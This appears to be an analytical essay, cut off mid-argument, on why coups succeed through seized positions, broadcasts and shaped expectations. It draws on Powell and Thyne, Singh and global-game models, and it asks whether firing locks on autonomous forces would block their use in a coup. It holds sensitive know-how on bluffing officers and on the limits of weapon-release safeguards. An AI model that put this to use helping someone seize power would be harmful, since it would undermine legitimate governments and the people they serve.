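# Why coups succeed through positioning and signaling rather than weapon release

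## What a coup is and what a lock on weapons controls

A coup d'état is a seizure of executive power from inside the state. The plotters are usually soldiers, sometimes ministers or police commanders, and they act within hours or days, mostly in the capital. Many political scientists who study coups think the outcome depends less on shooting than on what each officer expects the others to do. Plotters try to shape those expectations by occupying highly visible places, detaining the leader, and announcing that they have already won.

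If armies come to include robots and drones that act on general orders, one obvious safeguard is a lock that stops them from firing until a separate authority agrees. But plotters who win by occupying key sites and making the right broadcast may never need to fire, so the lock might not prevent most of what the machines could do for them.

### Coups, self-coups and their neighbours

Most scholars take their definition from the political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne. Their 2011 paper, *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, defines a coup attempt as an illegal, overt attempt by the military or other state elites to remove the sitting executive.

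Each part of that definition rules something out. The target has to be the chief executive, so a revolt by some Nepalese police against their officers over poor rations was a mutiny, because it never challenged the prime minister. The attackers have to belong to the state, though not necessarily to the army. Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, attempted a coup in 1962 and failed because he could not win support throughout the military. Counting only attempts by soldiers would exclude failures like his and make coups look more successful than they are. The act has to be illegal, which excludes the Thai general who in 2008 bluntly advised his prime minister to step down. It also has to be overt, so Powell and Thyne ignore plots and rumours, partly because governments have reason to invent them.

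Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators hold power for at least seven days. The Soviet officials who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991 held it for three, so their attempt counts as a failure. Powell and Thyne concede that a week is somewhat arbitrary. They considered asking instead whether the plotters installed a government of their own choosing, but that test breaks down when plotters do not want to govern. The Mauritanian officers who took power in 2005, for example, went on to hold elections and barred members of the military from running. A week seems a reasonable test here because the rest of the army has usually decided by then whether to go along, which is the decision the expectations theory is meant to explain.

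Civil wars and revolutions also bring down governments, but they differ from coups in who carries them out. Civil wars commonly draw in large parts of the population with no tie to the government. Rebels in El Salvador urged soldiers to defect when they launched a major offensive in 1981, but no part of the government helped them, so Powell and Thyne do not count the offensive as a coup. In a popular revolution, crowds put pressure on the government. South Korean students protested and rioted in 1960, and President Syngman Rhee eventually resigned, but no one inside the state tried to seize power. The definition also excludes overthrow by a foreign army, such as Tanzania's defeat of Idi Amin in 1979.

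Powell and Thyne set no minimum number of deaths for an event to count as a coup. They describe most attempts as bloodless, but they found 38 events in a widely used dataset of armed conflicts that they would call coups. A coup attempt can also turn into a civil war. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of a 2020 book by the political scientist Erica De Bruin, describes her comparison of two attempts in the Dominican Republic, a bloodless one in 1963 and one in 1965 that escalated into a civil war.

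A self-coup is an illegal attempt by a sitting leader to keep or extend power, for example by shutting down the legislature. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups because the executive stays in place, and they removed 52 from the older lists they worked from. The exclusion makes sense for counting coups, but self-coups still matter for weapon locks because the leader already commands the forces and may be the authority whose consent the lock requires.

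Niger had a borderline case on 29 August 2026. Soldiers attacked the main airport in Niamey, the capital, and tried to breach the perimeter of the presidential palace before forces loyal to the ruling general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, pushed them back. Associated Press' *Dozens of soldiers killed or arrested after an apparent mutiny* (2026) describes the event as an apparent mutiny, while allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes it as a failed coup. Two analysts in Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt* also disagree. Beatrice Bianchi, who advises a security institute in Dakar, calls it a coup attempt because no earlier mutiny was as violent. Héni Nsaibia, a researcher at a conflict-monitoring project, prefers to call it an effort to destabilize the regime. Bianchi may well have the right label, but the standard definition depends on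 whether the soldiers meant to remove Tchiani, not on how violent they were.

### How many coups, and how many succeed

Powell and Thyne began with 2,141 candidate events from 14 earlier lists. They rejected about 800, including 171 for which they could find no evidence that the event had happened, 167 in which nobody had openly moved to take power, and 153 in which earlier scholars had mistaken insurgent fighting for a coup. Their final list held 457 attempts in 94 countries from 1950 to 2010, of which 227, or about half, succeeded. Later updates brought the total to 491 attempts by the end of 2023, with 245 successes, again about half.

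The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, has a much longer list, with 1,161 events from 1945 to early 2026, mainly because it includes more kinds of events. It counts self-coups and 281 conspiracies, allows for rebels among the initiators, and covers efforts to displace the leaders of any branch of government, not only the executive. *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (Baker, Eltokhy and Guo, 2026) uses an earlier release of the same data but counts country-years, so a country with three coups in one year enters once.

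| Source | Period | What is counted | Total | Successful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powell and Thyne | 1950–2010 | Coup attempts | 457 | 227 | 49.7% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | Realized and attempted coups | 880 | 472 | 53.6% |
| Cline Center | 1945–early 2026 | The same, plus conspiracies | 1,161 | 472 | 40.7% |
| Baker and colleagues | 1950–2021 | Country-years with a coup | 839 | 376 | 44.8% |

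Most of the spread comes from the conspiracies. Baker and colleagues class 198 of their 463 failures as conspiratorial. No conspiratorial case succeeded, probably because the Cline Center treats "conspiracy" as a separate outcome from realized and unrealized coups. Without those cases, 376 of 641 attempts succeeded, or 59%. For attempts that reached an open move, "about half" is a fair summary of the success rate, give or take several percentage points.

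Agreement between the lists is weaker evidence than it looks, because their compilers borrow from one another. The Center for Systemic Peace, which maintains a third list, added cases after checking it against Powell and Thyne's in 2011. The Cline Center has added 66 events that Powell and Thyne had discarded and 47 from a newer dataset, Colpus.

Failed plotters risk prison, exile or death, so people who expect to lose mostly do not try. The success rate of one half therefore describes plotters who thought their chances were good, and does not mean that any group of disgruntled officers has an even chance. This selection makes it hard to learn from the record what any one part of a coup, such as a seized radio station or a column of tanks, contributes.

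Coup attempts have become rarer since the mid-1960s, but their success rate has not fallen. There were 12 successful coups in 1963 and another 12 in 1966. In Powell and Thyne's data, 12 of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

The figures for the last two years are provisional. Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau in November, and tried but failed to do so in Benin in December. For 2026, Powell and Thyne have tentatively listed the August attempt in Niger, which failed, and they warn that substantial revisions to the data are coming. That makes at least three attempts in 2025, two of them successful, and at least one in 2026. The Cline Center's figure will be higher. Its last annual review added 20 events, though that number can include conspiracies and cases from earlier years. In February 2026 the Center corrected a week-old release that had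 wrongly labeled an event of 26 November 2025, the date of the Guinea-Bissau takeover, as a conspiracy.

### Locks on weapons

Soldiers use "weapon release" to mean either firing a weapon at a target, as when a bomb leaves an aircraft, or authorizing someone to fire it. A safeguard can act on either the firing or the authorization, and nuclear weapons have long had both kinds.

A permissive action link is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon that interrupts the arming sequence until someone enters the right code. A higher authority holds the code and sends it to the unit guarding the weapon only with a valid order to use the weapon. More advanced versions also disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. President Kennedy ordered the devices in 1962 for American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO forces in Europe, where small American detachments had custody of warheads on allied bases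 and officials in Washington worried that someone might seize or use one without permission. A rebellious unit could still seize a locked weapon and drive away with it, but it could not set off a nuclear explosion without the code.

The two-person rule is a procedure and needs no special device in the weapon. At least two authorized people must be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon or its critical parts, and each must be trained well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The same principle applies to launch. In an American missile control centre, two officers each check that the order is genuine, and both must turn their launch switches at the same moment. The switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule guards against a trusted insider who goes mad or turns traitor and who may have every code he needs, but two people who collude can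 defeat it.

A release lock is a technical or procedural barrier that prevents lethal force until a separate authority consents. The authority must be separate because the lock is only a delay if the person who wants to fire also controls the consent, or can replace whoever does. Both nuclear safeguards also rely on the assumption that an order from the top is legitimate. That assumption is reasonable when the aim is to keep a rogue colonel from using a warhead, but it is a poor one when the president is the threat to the constitution.

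An autonomous force here means armed or unarmed machines that move, watch, block or fight under general orders, such as "Keep this compound closed until morning", without an operator directing each act. A fleet of vehicles that works out for itself how to close the compound qualifies, even if it is unarmed. The term excludes a drone whose pilot steers it and picks each target, and a single bomb-disposal robot under remote control.

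A release lock on such a force might be a break in the firing circuit that only an outside party can close, or a rule that a second official must approve each use of lethal force. Either form controls only whether the weapons are used. The vehicles can still drive to the palace, park across the gate all night and film whoever approaches. An engineer could build a wider lock that also covered movement or the acceptance of new orders, but that would be a different safeguard with different drawbacks. The nuclear precedents offer less guidance for it because machines that patrol a city, unlike warheads, have many important uses, most of them harmless on an ordinary day.

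### Two claims to test

The first claim is that positions and expectations mainly decide coups. Its best-known advocate, the political scientist Naunihal Singh, treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which each person's best choice is to do what enough others will do. In an extreme case from De Bruin's book, quoted by The Strategy Bridge, plotters who can coordinate widely in advance may not have to move troops visibly and can simply announce that they have taken power. The first claim is about real coups, so evidence on violence and failed attempts can count for or against it.

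The second claim is that a release lock would therefore not block most of what autonomous forces contribute to a coup. This can't be tested directly, because the coup datasets record what human soldiers and officials did. Any statement about autonomous forces has to be inferred from that record.

The second claim does not follow automatically from the first. De Bruin also writes that "the threat of violence underlies all coup attempts", and if she is right, a seized position may shape expectations because of the guns behind it. A sentry with an unloaded rifle can hold a doorway for hours against people who do not know it is unloaded, but for a much shorter time against people who do. Machines under a release lock could be in the same situation. Whether they would still impress a wavering officer depends on what he knows about the lock and whether he thinks the plotters can open it.

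The word "mainly" is also a problem because it describes an average over past coups, in which plotters needed human soldiers to take part. Plotters with machines might go ahead in exactly the cases where too few soldiers would have joined them. In those cases, somebody is also likely to resist, and the ability to fire could matter far more than it did in the average coup since 1950.

The word "most" could refer to the tasks in a coup or to coup attempts. A release lock might leave nearly all the tasks that machines could perform untouched and still stop a good share of attempts, if the plotters cannot do without the few tasks it blocks. It could stop almost none if they have enough loyal riflemen to do the shooting themselves.

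## Why officers join the side they expect to win

When a coup begins, an officer outside the plot has to take a side before he knows which will win. If he chooses wrongly, he may face prison or a firing squad, and he usually can't find out how many of his colleagues have already chosen. In *Seizing Power* (2014), Singh built a theory of coups on that choice, using 300 hours of interviews with participants and a list of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000.

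### Battles, elections and coordination games

Singh compares three accounts of what decides a coup, one of which treats it as a small battle. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017), a historian's review of Singh's book, associates this account mainly with the strategist Edward Luttwak, who stressed secrecy, speed, good intelligence and tactical skill. If this account is right, the stronger or more competent side should usually win, plotters who personally command fighting units should have an advantage over those who don't, and evenly matched sides should fight hard.

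Another account treats a coup as a violent election, in which each side tries to persuade the undecided that it is in the right. If so, popular plotters should beat unpopular governments, and an officer's politics should predict which side he joins.

Singh explains coups as coordination games. If he is right, officers should side with whomever they expect most other officers to back, even if that side has fewer troops or they dislike its politics. Bloodshed should be rare, because a side has little reason to fight on once the supporters it expected have joined the other side.

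According to the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, Singh formalizes the idea with a textbook game known as the battle of the sexes, in which a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different entertainments. Suppose that two officers must each back the coup or the government, and that one prefers the coup and the other the government. Each gets 2 points if they both back the side he prefers, 1 point if they both back the other side, and nothing if they split and their soldiers face each other in the street. The officer who prefers the coup should back it if he thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that his colleague will, while the officer who prefers the government needs at least a two-in-three chance. Their politics therefore affects how likely a colleague's support must be before they join, but strong expectations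 can outweigh it. Both should back the coup if each thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will, and both should stay loyal if each puts that chance at 20%.

The zero for a split is the important assumption here, and Singh's interviews support it. He studied seven coup attempts in Ghana between 1967 and 1981 and spoke to officers from both sides. Orbach reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They cited self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers, both of which pushed them towards the likely winner. Rabinowitz adds that they were reluctant to put their men in unnecessary danger or to start a firefight within their own army.

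In interviews of this kind, officers may misstate their motives. Years later, an officer who switched sides has good reason to say he did it out of concern for his men, and one who backed a hated government has good reason to say he was only being realistic. The range of cases is also narrow. Orbach points out that seven of Singh's eight case studies are Ghanaian (the other is the Soviet attempt of 1991), and that a list starting in 1950 leaves out the coups of interwar Europe, China and Japan. Rabinowitz objects to two of the Ghanaian cases. In 1975 Ghana's military ruler purged mid-ranking officers and concentrated power in himself, which most scholars would not count as a coup. In 1967, Singh argues, the plotters nearly won because they controlled the flow of information, but mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested them. Rabinowitz sees this as a case of loyalty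 defeating coordination. That reading seems right, because the officers made the arrests amid the confusion instead of waiting to see what everyone else would do.

Orbach also thinks Singh is too quick to dismiss ideology. The German officers who tried to kill Hitler in July 1944 and their opponents both believed that soldiers would not follow a coup while he was alive. Once it became clear that he had survived, the plotters could no longer credibly claim that the whole army was with them. In Tokyo in February 1936, senior officers wavered over a revolt by their juniors until the emperor ordered them to put it down. Because they regarded his authority as divine, no one with influence could support the rebels after that.

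These cases do refute the claim that ideology is irrelevant. I would not count them as a defeat for the coordination account, though.

Each officer predicts what his colleagues will do from what he knows about them, and an ideology that most of them share is a large part of that knowledge. Even a German general who despised Hitler had to consider how soldiers who did not despise him would act.

### What the plotters' rank shows

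Singh's main statistical evidence concerns the plotters' rank. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) describes his three levels. Attempts from the top usually involve generals. Attempts from the middle come from majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels, who command the fighting units. Attempts from the bottom come from enlisted men, non-commissioned officers and junior officers up to captain. Of Singh's 471 attempts, 238 succeeded, and 197 came from the middle or the bottom. According to Orbach's summary, the chance of success grows with the ringleaders' rank.

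This is hard for the battle account to explain. A colonel can give orders directly to a regiment, while a general more often works at a headquarters and reaches the troops through colonels. If firepower in hand decided coups, the middle ranks should do at least as well as the top. Singh's explanation is that senior officers have more "soft power", meaning connections, influence and some control over what other officers hear. A general's claim that the army is behind him is easy to believe, whereas the same claim from a captain suggests a breakdown of discipline in the barracks. Singh calls this "making a fact", and Sutton (2016), in a review also titled *Seizing Power*, describes it as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already defected.

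Albrecht and colleagues found a similar pattern in their own data on 477 military coup attempts from 1950 to 2017. They sorted plotters by political position instead of rank. They classed insiders such as defence ministers, chiefs of staff, heads of the services and members of a ruling junta as elite officers, and everyone else as combat officers. Elite officers succeeded in 76.4% of their 191 attempts, and combat officers in 29% of their 286.

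Sorting coups by the plotters' rank often gives different results from sorting them by political position. Egypt's 1952 coup counts as a combat officers' coup even though General Naguib took part, because Colonel Nasser led it from outside the political elite. Nasser's 1954 move against Naguib counts as an elite coup because he was in the junta by then, though still a colonel. By another scholar's coding, 49 of the combat officers' coups had a general among the plotters, and 40 of the elite coups had none. So the advantage seems to come at least partly from being an insider, and rank is only a rough guide to who is one.

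Sutton raises the most serious difficulty, that higher rank may simply bring more hard power. A general formally commands several brigades and a colonel one, but during a coup the general has those brigades only if the colonels obey him, which depends on what they expect one another to do. The rank pattern is therefore evidence against a version of the battle account in which plotters fight with the troops they personally control. But it is consistent with both Singh's theory and a version in which generals win because their subordinates are in the habit of obeying. Insiders also have better access to the leader and better information about when he is vulnerable, either of which could raise their success rate without any bluffing.

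Sutton also notes that Singh's statistics rest on only two correlates, rank and the outcome of earlier coups. Singh thinks past results shape what officers expect from the next attempt. Rabinowitz doubts this, because officers can easily blame earlier failures on incompetent plotters and still follow a new leader they respect.

The Soviet coup attempt of August 1991 is better evidence against the battle account than the rank statistics are. The plotters had the support of the high command and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president. As Orbach retells Singh's analysis, Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that officers were deserting the plotters in great numbers, and the plotters became so sure their own troops would disobey that they called off their attack on the parliament. The attempt also shows that the rank pattern is only a tendency, since it was led from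 the very top and still failed.

### When a wavering officer joins

Baker and colleagues adapted a standard economic model of this kind of choice to coups and fitted it to data. For simplicity, they describe the players as citizens, but they say the players could equally be military officers. This section treats them as officers.

An officer who joins a winning coup gains b, which stands for promotion, office or whatever else he hopes to get from it. An officer who joins a losing coup loses 1. An officer who stays out gets nothing either way. If he thinks the coup will succeed with probability P, joining is worth

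Pb − (1 − P),

which is zero or more when P is at least 1/(1 + b). If b is 1, he needs even odds. If b is 3, one chance in four is enough.

The coup succeeds if the share of officers who join reaches the strength of the regime, θ. A regime with θ at or below 0 falls even if nobody joins, and one with θ above 1 survives even if everybody does. Between those values, the outcome depends on how many officers join. Weapons still matter in the model, because a better-armed palace guard raises θ, so more officers must defect before the government falls.

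Suppose that θ is 0.6, that every officer knows this, and that each knows the others know it. Two outcomes are then stable. If each officer expects the others to join, they all join and win, but if each expects the others to stay out, they all stay out and the government survives. The payoffs don't determine which outcome occurs.

A global game is a coordination game in which each player has slightly different information, and this small change can leave only one equilibrium. Each officer now has his own estimate of θ, which might come from barracks gossip or the mood of his men, and he joins if the estimate is below some cutoff. If everyone's estimates are very accurate, an officer whose estimate is right at the cutoff knows θ almost exactly but can't tell whether most of his colleagues' estimates are slightly higher or slightly lower than his. Any share of joiners from 0 to 1 seems equally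 likely to him, so he puts the chance that the share reaches θ at 1 − θ.

That officer is indifferent between joining and staying out when 1 − θ equals 1/(1 + b). Rearranging gives the strongest regime that the coup can bring down, usually written θ*:

θ* = b/(1 + b).

If the reward officers expect, b, is 1, regimes with a strength of up to 0.5 fall. If b is 3, regimes with a strength of up to 0.75 fall. A regime of strength 0.6 would therefore survive if officers expected the smaller reward but fall if they expected the larger one, even with the same guards and weapons.

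### What a shared belief changes

When private estimates are less accurate, officers also rely on what everyone believed beforehand. Baker and colleagues give all of them a common starting belief about the regime's strength, with mean z and a standard deviation of 1. Each officer's own estimate is then off by a random error with standard deviation σ. The condition for θ* becomes

Φ[(σ(θ* − z) − q(θ*)) / √(σ² + 1)] = 1/(1 + b).

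Here Φ turns a value into the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below it, and q does the reverse.

When b and σ are both 1, the right-hand side is one half, so the expression inside Φ is zero and the condition becomes θ* = Φ(θ* − z). The solution is 0.50 if officers initially expect a mean strength of 0.5, and about 0.78 if they expect 0. A regime with a true strength of 0.6 therefore survives under the first expectation and falls under the second, although neither side's weapons have changed.

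The table below splits that change into two parts. In the middle row, each officer privately lowers his expectation to 0 but thinks his colleagues still expect 0.5 and will behave as before. All the figures are illustrative, calculated from the equation and its payoffs rather than measured from a real army.

| What officers expect | An officer joins if his own estimate is at most | Strongest regime that falls | Share who join against a regime of strength 0.6 |
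|---|---|---|---|
| All expect 0.5 and know that the others do | 0.50 | 0.50 | 46% |
| Each privately expects 0 and thinks the others expect 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 66% |
| All expect 0 and know that the others do | 1.57 | 0.78 | 83% |

About half of the rise from 0.50 to 0.78 comes from what each officer learns about the regime, and the other half comes from what he learns about his colleagues. Once he knows that they also expect a weak regime, he expects more of them to join. He then thinks the coup is more likely to win and becomes more willing to join it, and his colleagues reason the same way about him. A regime of strength 0.7 would survive if every officer heard the bad news in private, but would fall if they all heard it together.

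Something everyone knows becomes common knowledge only when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The politics site Good Authority traces Singh's use of the idea to the political scientist Michael Chwe. A public signal, such as a national broadcast, can create common knowledge because all the relevant people receive it and know the others have received it.

Street protest can work the same way. In Casper and Tyson's *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (2014), protests combine what ordinary citizens know about a leader and reveal it to all the elites at once. Elites in the model "overreact" to protest, giving it more weight than its content warrants, because they know other elites saw it too. Casper and Tyson also found that protests increase coups more in countries with free media, where more of the elite can be sure the others have heard about them.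 Baker and colleagues offer some support. When they let protest affect both parts of their fuller model, it was associated with more coup attempts and weaker regimes, although the link to weaker regimes was not statistically clear in their simpler model.

Public belief matters much more when officers have little private information. If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, changing the shared expectation from 0.5 to 0 moves the threshold only from 0.50 to 0.52, and a regime of strength 0.6 survives either way. As private information becomes exact, public belief stops mattering and the threshold returns to b/(1 + b). Confusion therefore gives an advantage to whoever can shape what everyone hears, and that advantage should fade as officers telephone one another and find out what is happening. Once σ rises above about 2.5, officers rely so heavily on the shared belief that more than one outcome can be stable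 again, and the model may no longer give a single prediction.

The model also assumes that officers interpret what they hear correctly and that their starting belief is right on average, so nobody has fooled them. But the plotters Singh describes bluff, and an experienced officer knows that plotters claim to have won whether or not they have. The calculation shows how much a shared belief can influence officers' choices once they hold it, but it gives no reason to think that a false announcement would produce that belief.

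Laboratory evidence for this kind of reasoning is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Heinemann that gives only limited support to the global-game prediction of which outcome people will settle on. They also cite 2021 work by Helland and colleagues in which k-level reasoning, a simpler theory that people think only a few steps ahead about what others will do, often explained behaviour better. In the example above, an officer who assumes that each of his colleagues has privately changed his mind but thinks he is alone has reasoned one step further than the officers in the middle row. If every officer stopped there, the threshold would be about 0.71 instead of 0.78. Public news would still matter more than private news, but by less than the full theory implies. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to officers who could be executed for guessing wrong.

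### What the coup record adds

Baker and colleagues fitted the model to 10,764 country-years, of which the 839 with a coup make up about 8%.

Coup datasets rarely record what share of potential supporters joined each attempt, so the study used descriptions of the attempts instead. It classed attempts coded as popular as "strong", assuming that at least 90% of potential participants joined, and attempts coded as conspiratorial as "weak", assuming that at most 10% did. None of the 198 weak attempts succeeded, compared with 71 of the 82 strong ones (87%) and 305 of the 559 that fitted neither description (55%).

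That is the pattern we would expect if coups depend on how many people join, but the labels are doubtful measures of participation. Nobody counted the participants, and whoever coded an attempt probably knew how it ended. A successful coup attracts supporters in its final hours, so it may be recorded as popular. When police break up a plot, the evidence left behind points to only a few conspirators. The zero is the least informative figure because of how the Cline Center classifies conspiracies. The gap between 87% and 55% is more informative, but even there "popular" may refer to crowds in the street rather than support within the army.

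These proxies also determine the estimate of how well informed the participants were. In the version of the model without country characteristics, σ is about 1.02, very close to the value of 1 in the worked example. This estimate is shaky because it depends on mismatches between participation and outcome, which are scarce. The whole dataset has no weak successes and only 11 strong failures, and the smaller sample behind Baker and colleagues' preferred version has just 3 strong failures. When they changed the cutoffs for weak and strong to 5% and 95%, their estimates of σ generally rose. So the record is compatible with officers knowing little enough for public belief to matter, but it doesn't establish this.

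### Purges, and what a success rate measures

In Baker and colleagues' model, an officer can stay out without penalty, but real officers often can't, because the winners may punish people who failed to help them. This fear is central to *When Coups Win* (2026), in which Capozza argues that because winners purge losers, waverers hurry to join instead of waiting for others to take the risk.

A small change to the earlier payoffs illustrates the effect, though it is much simpler than Capozza's own model. If an officer who stays out of a successful coup loses p, he should join when he puts the chance of success at 1/(1 + b + p) or more. If b is 1 and p is 2, he needs one chance in four instead of even odds, and with near-perfect private information the strongest regime that falls rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Threatening a purge with p = 2 has the same effect as raising the reward from 1 to 3, and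 the plotters don't have to carry it out until they have won.

Capozza thinks this has a limit, because purges also hurt those who carry them out, and "a junta feared enough is a junta not worth joining". He also argues that selective terror protects a government while indiscriminate terror topples it. The same incentives may explain why. If a government punishes only the officers who joined a failed coup, an officer has a reason to stay out. If it punishes the whole officer corps, staying out won't protect him, and he might as well join the plotters.

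Capozza also disagrees with Baker and colleagues about what makes a coup large enough to win. They count the share of people who join, while he argues that arms, command and proximity determine how much a participant matters, so extra numbers alone add nothing. His account fits the success of political insiders in Albrecht and colleagues' data better than a head count does. It also gives weapons a direct role, though only as one of three factors.

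Capozza's most important argument is that the success rate of coups reflects the plotters' own balance of risk and reward, not the strength of the regimes they attack. He says plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk of hanging. If they want success as much as they fear failure, they will act once they have even odds, so about half of such attempts will succeed, whether the country's governments are generally strong or weak. If governments become sturdier, fewer groups reach even odds and the number of attempts falls, but about half of them still succeed.

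The argument helps explain why coup attempts have become much rarer since the 1960s while their success rate has barely moved, and why Albrecht and colleagues found remarkably similar success rates across world regions. It also exposes a weakness in the model Baker and colleagues estimated. They assume that an attempt occurs whenever b is positive, regardless of how strong the regime is. When they simulate a change that weakens regimes, successful coups rise from 173 to about 200, but the number of attempts stays at exactly 398 because they have ruled out plotters who consider their chances first. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that models attempts and outcomes together, found that the anticipated chance of success significantly affects whether plotters try.

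Still, Capozza probably goes too far in saying that the success rate reveals nothing about regimes. In Baker and colleagues' data, the regimes that fell were on average 5.7 years past their last major transition, against 11.5 years for those that survived an attempt. Output per person fell by an average of 2.1% in years with a successful coup and rose by 0.2% in years with a failed one. If plotters always moved at the same odds, these differences should not appear. Perhaps plotters in young regimes hold out for better odds, but it seems at least as likely that plotters misjudge their chances or that events force them to move before they are ready.

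Capozza's argument is a bigger problem for the rank pattern than for the overall success rate. He attributes the higher success of the actors with the least firepower to the risks and rewards that different plotters face. A chief of staff with a comfortable position has a lot to lose and can wait for a very good opportunity. A captain who expects nothing from the present government may act on poor odds. Generals would then succeed more often even if they were no better than captains at persuading other officers to follow them. A fairer comparison between the ranks would use attempts that plotters launched early because they feared arrest, since those plotters did not choose their moment.

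## How seized places and broadcasts shape what officers expect

In the first hours of a coup, plotters try to convince other officers that its success is already settled, so that they act accordingly. Singh calls this "making a fact." In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), he says that a coup-maker who does this well claims the support of everybody in the military, so that resistance looks minor and futile.

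When plotters claim to be in control, the claim is usually untrue. In WNYC Studios' radio guide *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition*, Singh points out that a coup is a struggle between factions of the military. A reporter who says that "the military" has taken over is therefore repeating the plotters' line. Singh says they claim control early to create self-fulfilling expectations.

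### What a seized place tells other officers

Plotters who hold a place can affect officers' expectations in three ways. They may deny the government a means of speaking or moving. The presence of their soldiers may show that some units have already defected. And if everyone can see the soldiers, and knows that everyone else can, the seizure may create common knowledge that the coup is serious. These effects don't always occur together. A communications failure at army headquarters hampers the government without revealing that any unit has changed sides. An empty ministry at night has little practical use, but tanks outside it can still show morning commuters that some units have defected.

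A national broadcaster offers all three, and denying it to the leader matters because a leader who can still speak can contradict the plotters. Hugo Chávez, then an army officer, led a coup attempt in Venezuela in 1992. Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin note in *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup* that the president was able to address the country on television and reverse the coup. If the plotters had kept him off the air, officers elsewhere would have had only the plotters' account of events.

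Blocking a road delays loyal troops. Closing an airport may keep out a leader who is abroad, and it also publicizes the coup, because travellers, airlines and foreign embassies all notice within hours. Burundi's president was out of the country when soldiers moved against him in 2015, and thousands of people celebrated in the streets. The attempt failed, and his return must have done much to convince any officer still in doubt that he remained in power.

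During the few hours that decide a coup, most government buildings matter less for their practical use than for what people already associate with them. An officer who hears that rebels hold the presidential palace or the defence ministry assumes that somebody should have stopped them, and wonders why nobody did.

A position can be ambiguous on its own. Tanks outside a palace could be there to attack the president or to protect him, and a distant observer can't tell which. Plotters who hold a building need to tell others what that means, and they need visible evidence to support what they broadcast. This may be why seized buildings and broadcasts so often appear together.

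The same facts also fit the view that coups are small battles. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) describes the Greek coup of 1967, in which tanks occupied ministries and vital infrastructure. According to the paper, the coup was bloodless because nobody had the means to oppose the army's mechanized forces. On that reading, the coup succeeded because those forces were stronger, and what officers expected of one another hardly mattered.

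In their own data for 1979 to 2019, Choulis and his co-authors found that armies with more armoured vehicles per soldier were less likely to attempt coups. This counts somewhat against the idea that armour makes coups easier to win, because armies with more of it should then attempt more of them. They explain the finding by arguing that armour makes a split between units far more destructive, so officers become more afraid of starting a coup their colleagues won't join. That fits the coordination account well. But they also discuss a rival explanation, that generals with expensive equipment are happier with the government, and a link between armour and fewer coups can't by itself show which explanation is right.

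### How a false claim of victory can come true

A claim of victory alone should hardly persuade an experienced officer, because plotters with no support would make it too. A signal is more credible the harder it would be for a weak group to send.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a 40% chance that a coup has wide support in the army. Suppose also that plotters with wide support have a 90% chance of still holding the state broadcaster the next morning, and isolated plotters have a 30% chance. If he turns on the television that morning and sees that the plotters still hold it, he should raise his estimate to 67%, which is enough for him to join if he was waiting for at least a 50% chance of wide support.

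In three cases out of ten, the isolated plotters get the same benefit because they hold the station through luck or surprise. Officers take this as evidence of wide support, and some join them, which gives the plotters the support they were pretending to have. The bluff depends on the station being hard to hold, because if any small group could hold it, officers would learn nothing from seeing one there.

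Lukyanov and Makhmudova (2025), in *Public Communication in Regime Change games*, study a formal version of this contest. As in Baker and colleagues' model, each person sees the regime's strength, θ, with some random error. But here the regime can spend money to make everybody's estimate higher by y, and the opposition can spend money to make it lower by z, so what a person sees is

θ + y − z + error.

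The people in the model are citizens who take what they see at face value, but officers could be in the same position. Suppose that officers join only if they see at least even odds of success, that their errors in judging the regime's strength have a standard deviation of 1, and that its actual strength is 0.6. With no propaganda, 46% of them join and the regime survives. If the plotters make it look weaker by 0.5, 66% join and it falls, even though its actual strength is still 0.6.

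This result depends mostly on the assumption that officers take the news at face value. Officers who knew that the plotters had shaded the news by 0.5 would add it back, and the share who joined would return to 46%. Lukyanov and Makhmudova defend the assumption as a benchmark for people overwhelmed by conflicting stories, which fairly describes the officers in some barracks on the morning of a coup. In Edmond's *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (2013), people understand that the regime has a reason to mislead them, but propaganda can still work because they cannot fully separate it from the truth.

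Lukyanov and Makhmudova find that a regime on the brink of collapse stays silent while its opponents keep talking, which is hard to reconcile with real coups. In their model, a regime at the tipping point gains nothing by surviving, so it has no reason to put resources into propaganda. Real presidents in that position have a great deal to gain by surviving, and in 1992 the Venezuelan president immediately sought to appear on television.

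A bluff can also work on officers who see through it. An officer may know that the plotters are lying about the size of their support. But if he thinks his colleagues believe them, he still expects his colleagues to join, and he has nearly as much reason to join as if the claim were true.

### Why a broadcast differs from many private messages

Suppose the plotters call 200 officers separately and tell each one that the army supports the coup. Each officer gets the same message he would have heard in a broadcast, but he doesn't know whether the other 199 got a call or what the plotters told them. Asking one another directly would take 19,900 separate conversations, and even then two officers could not be sure what a third had said to a fourth. If the plotters broadcast the message when everyone is known to be watching, each officer knows within a minute that the others have heard it and know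 that he has too.

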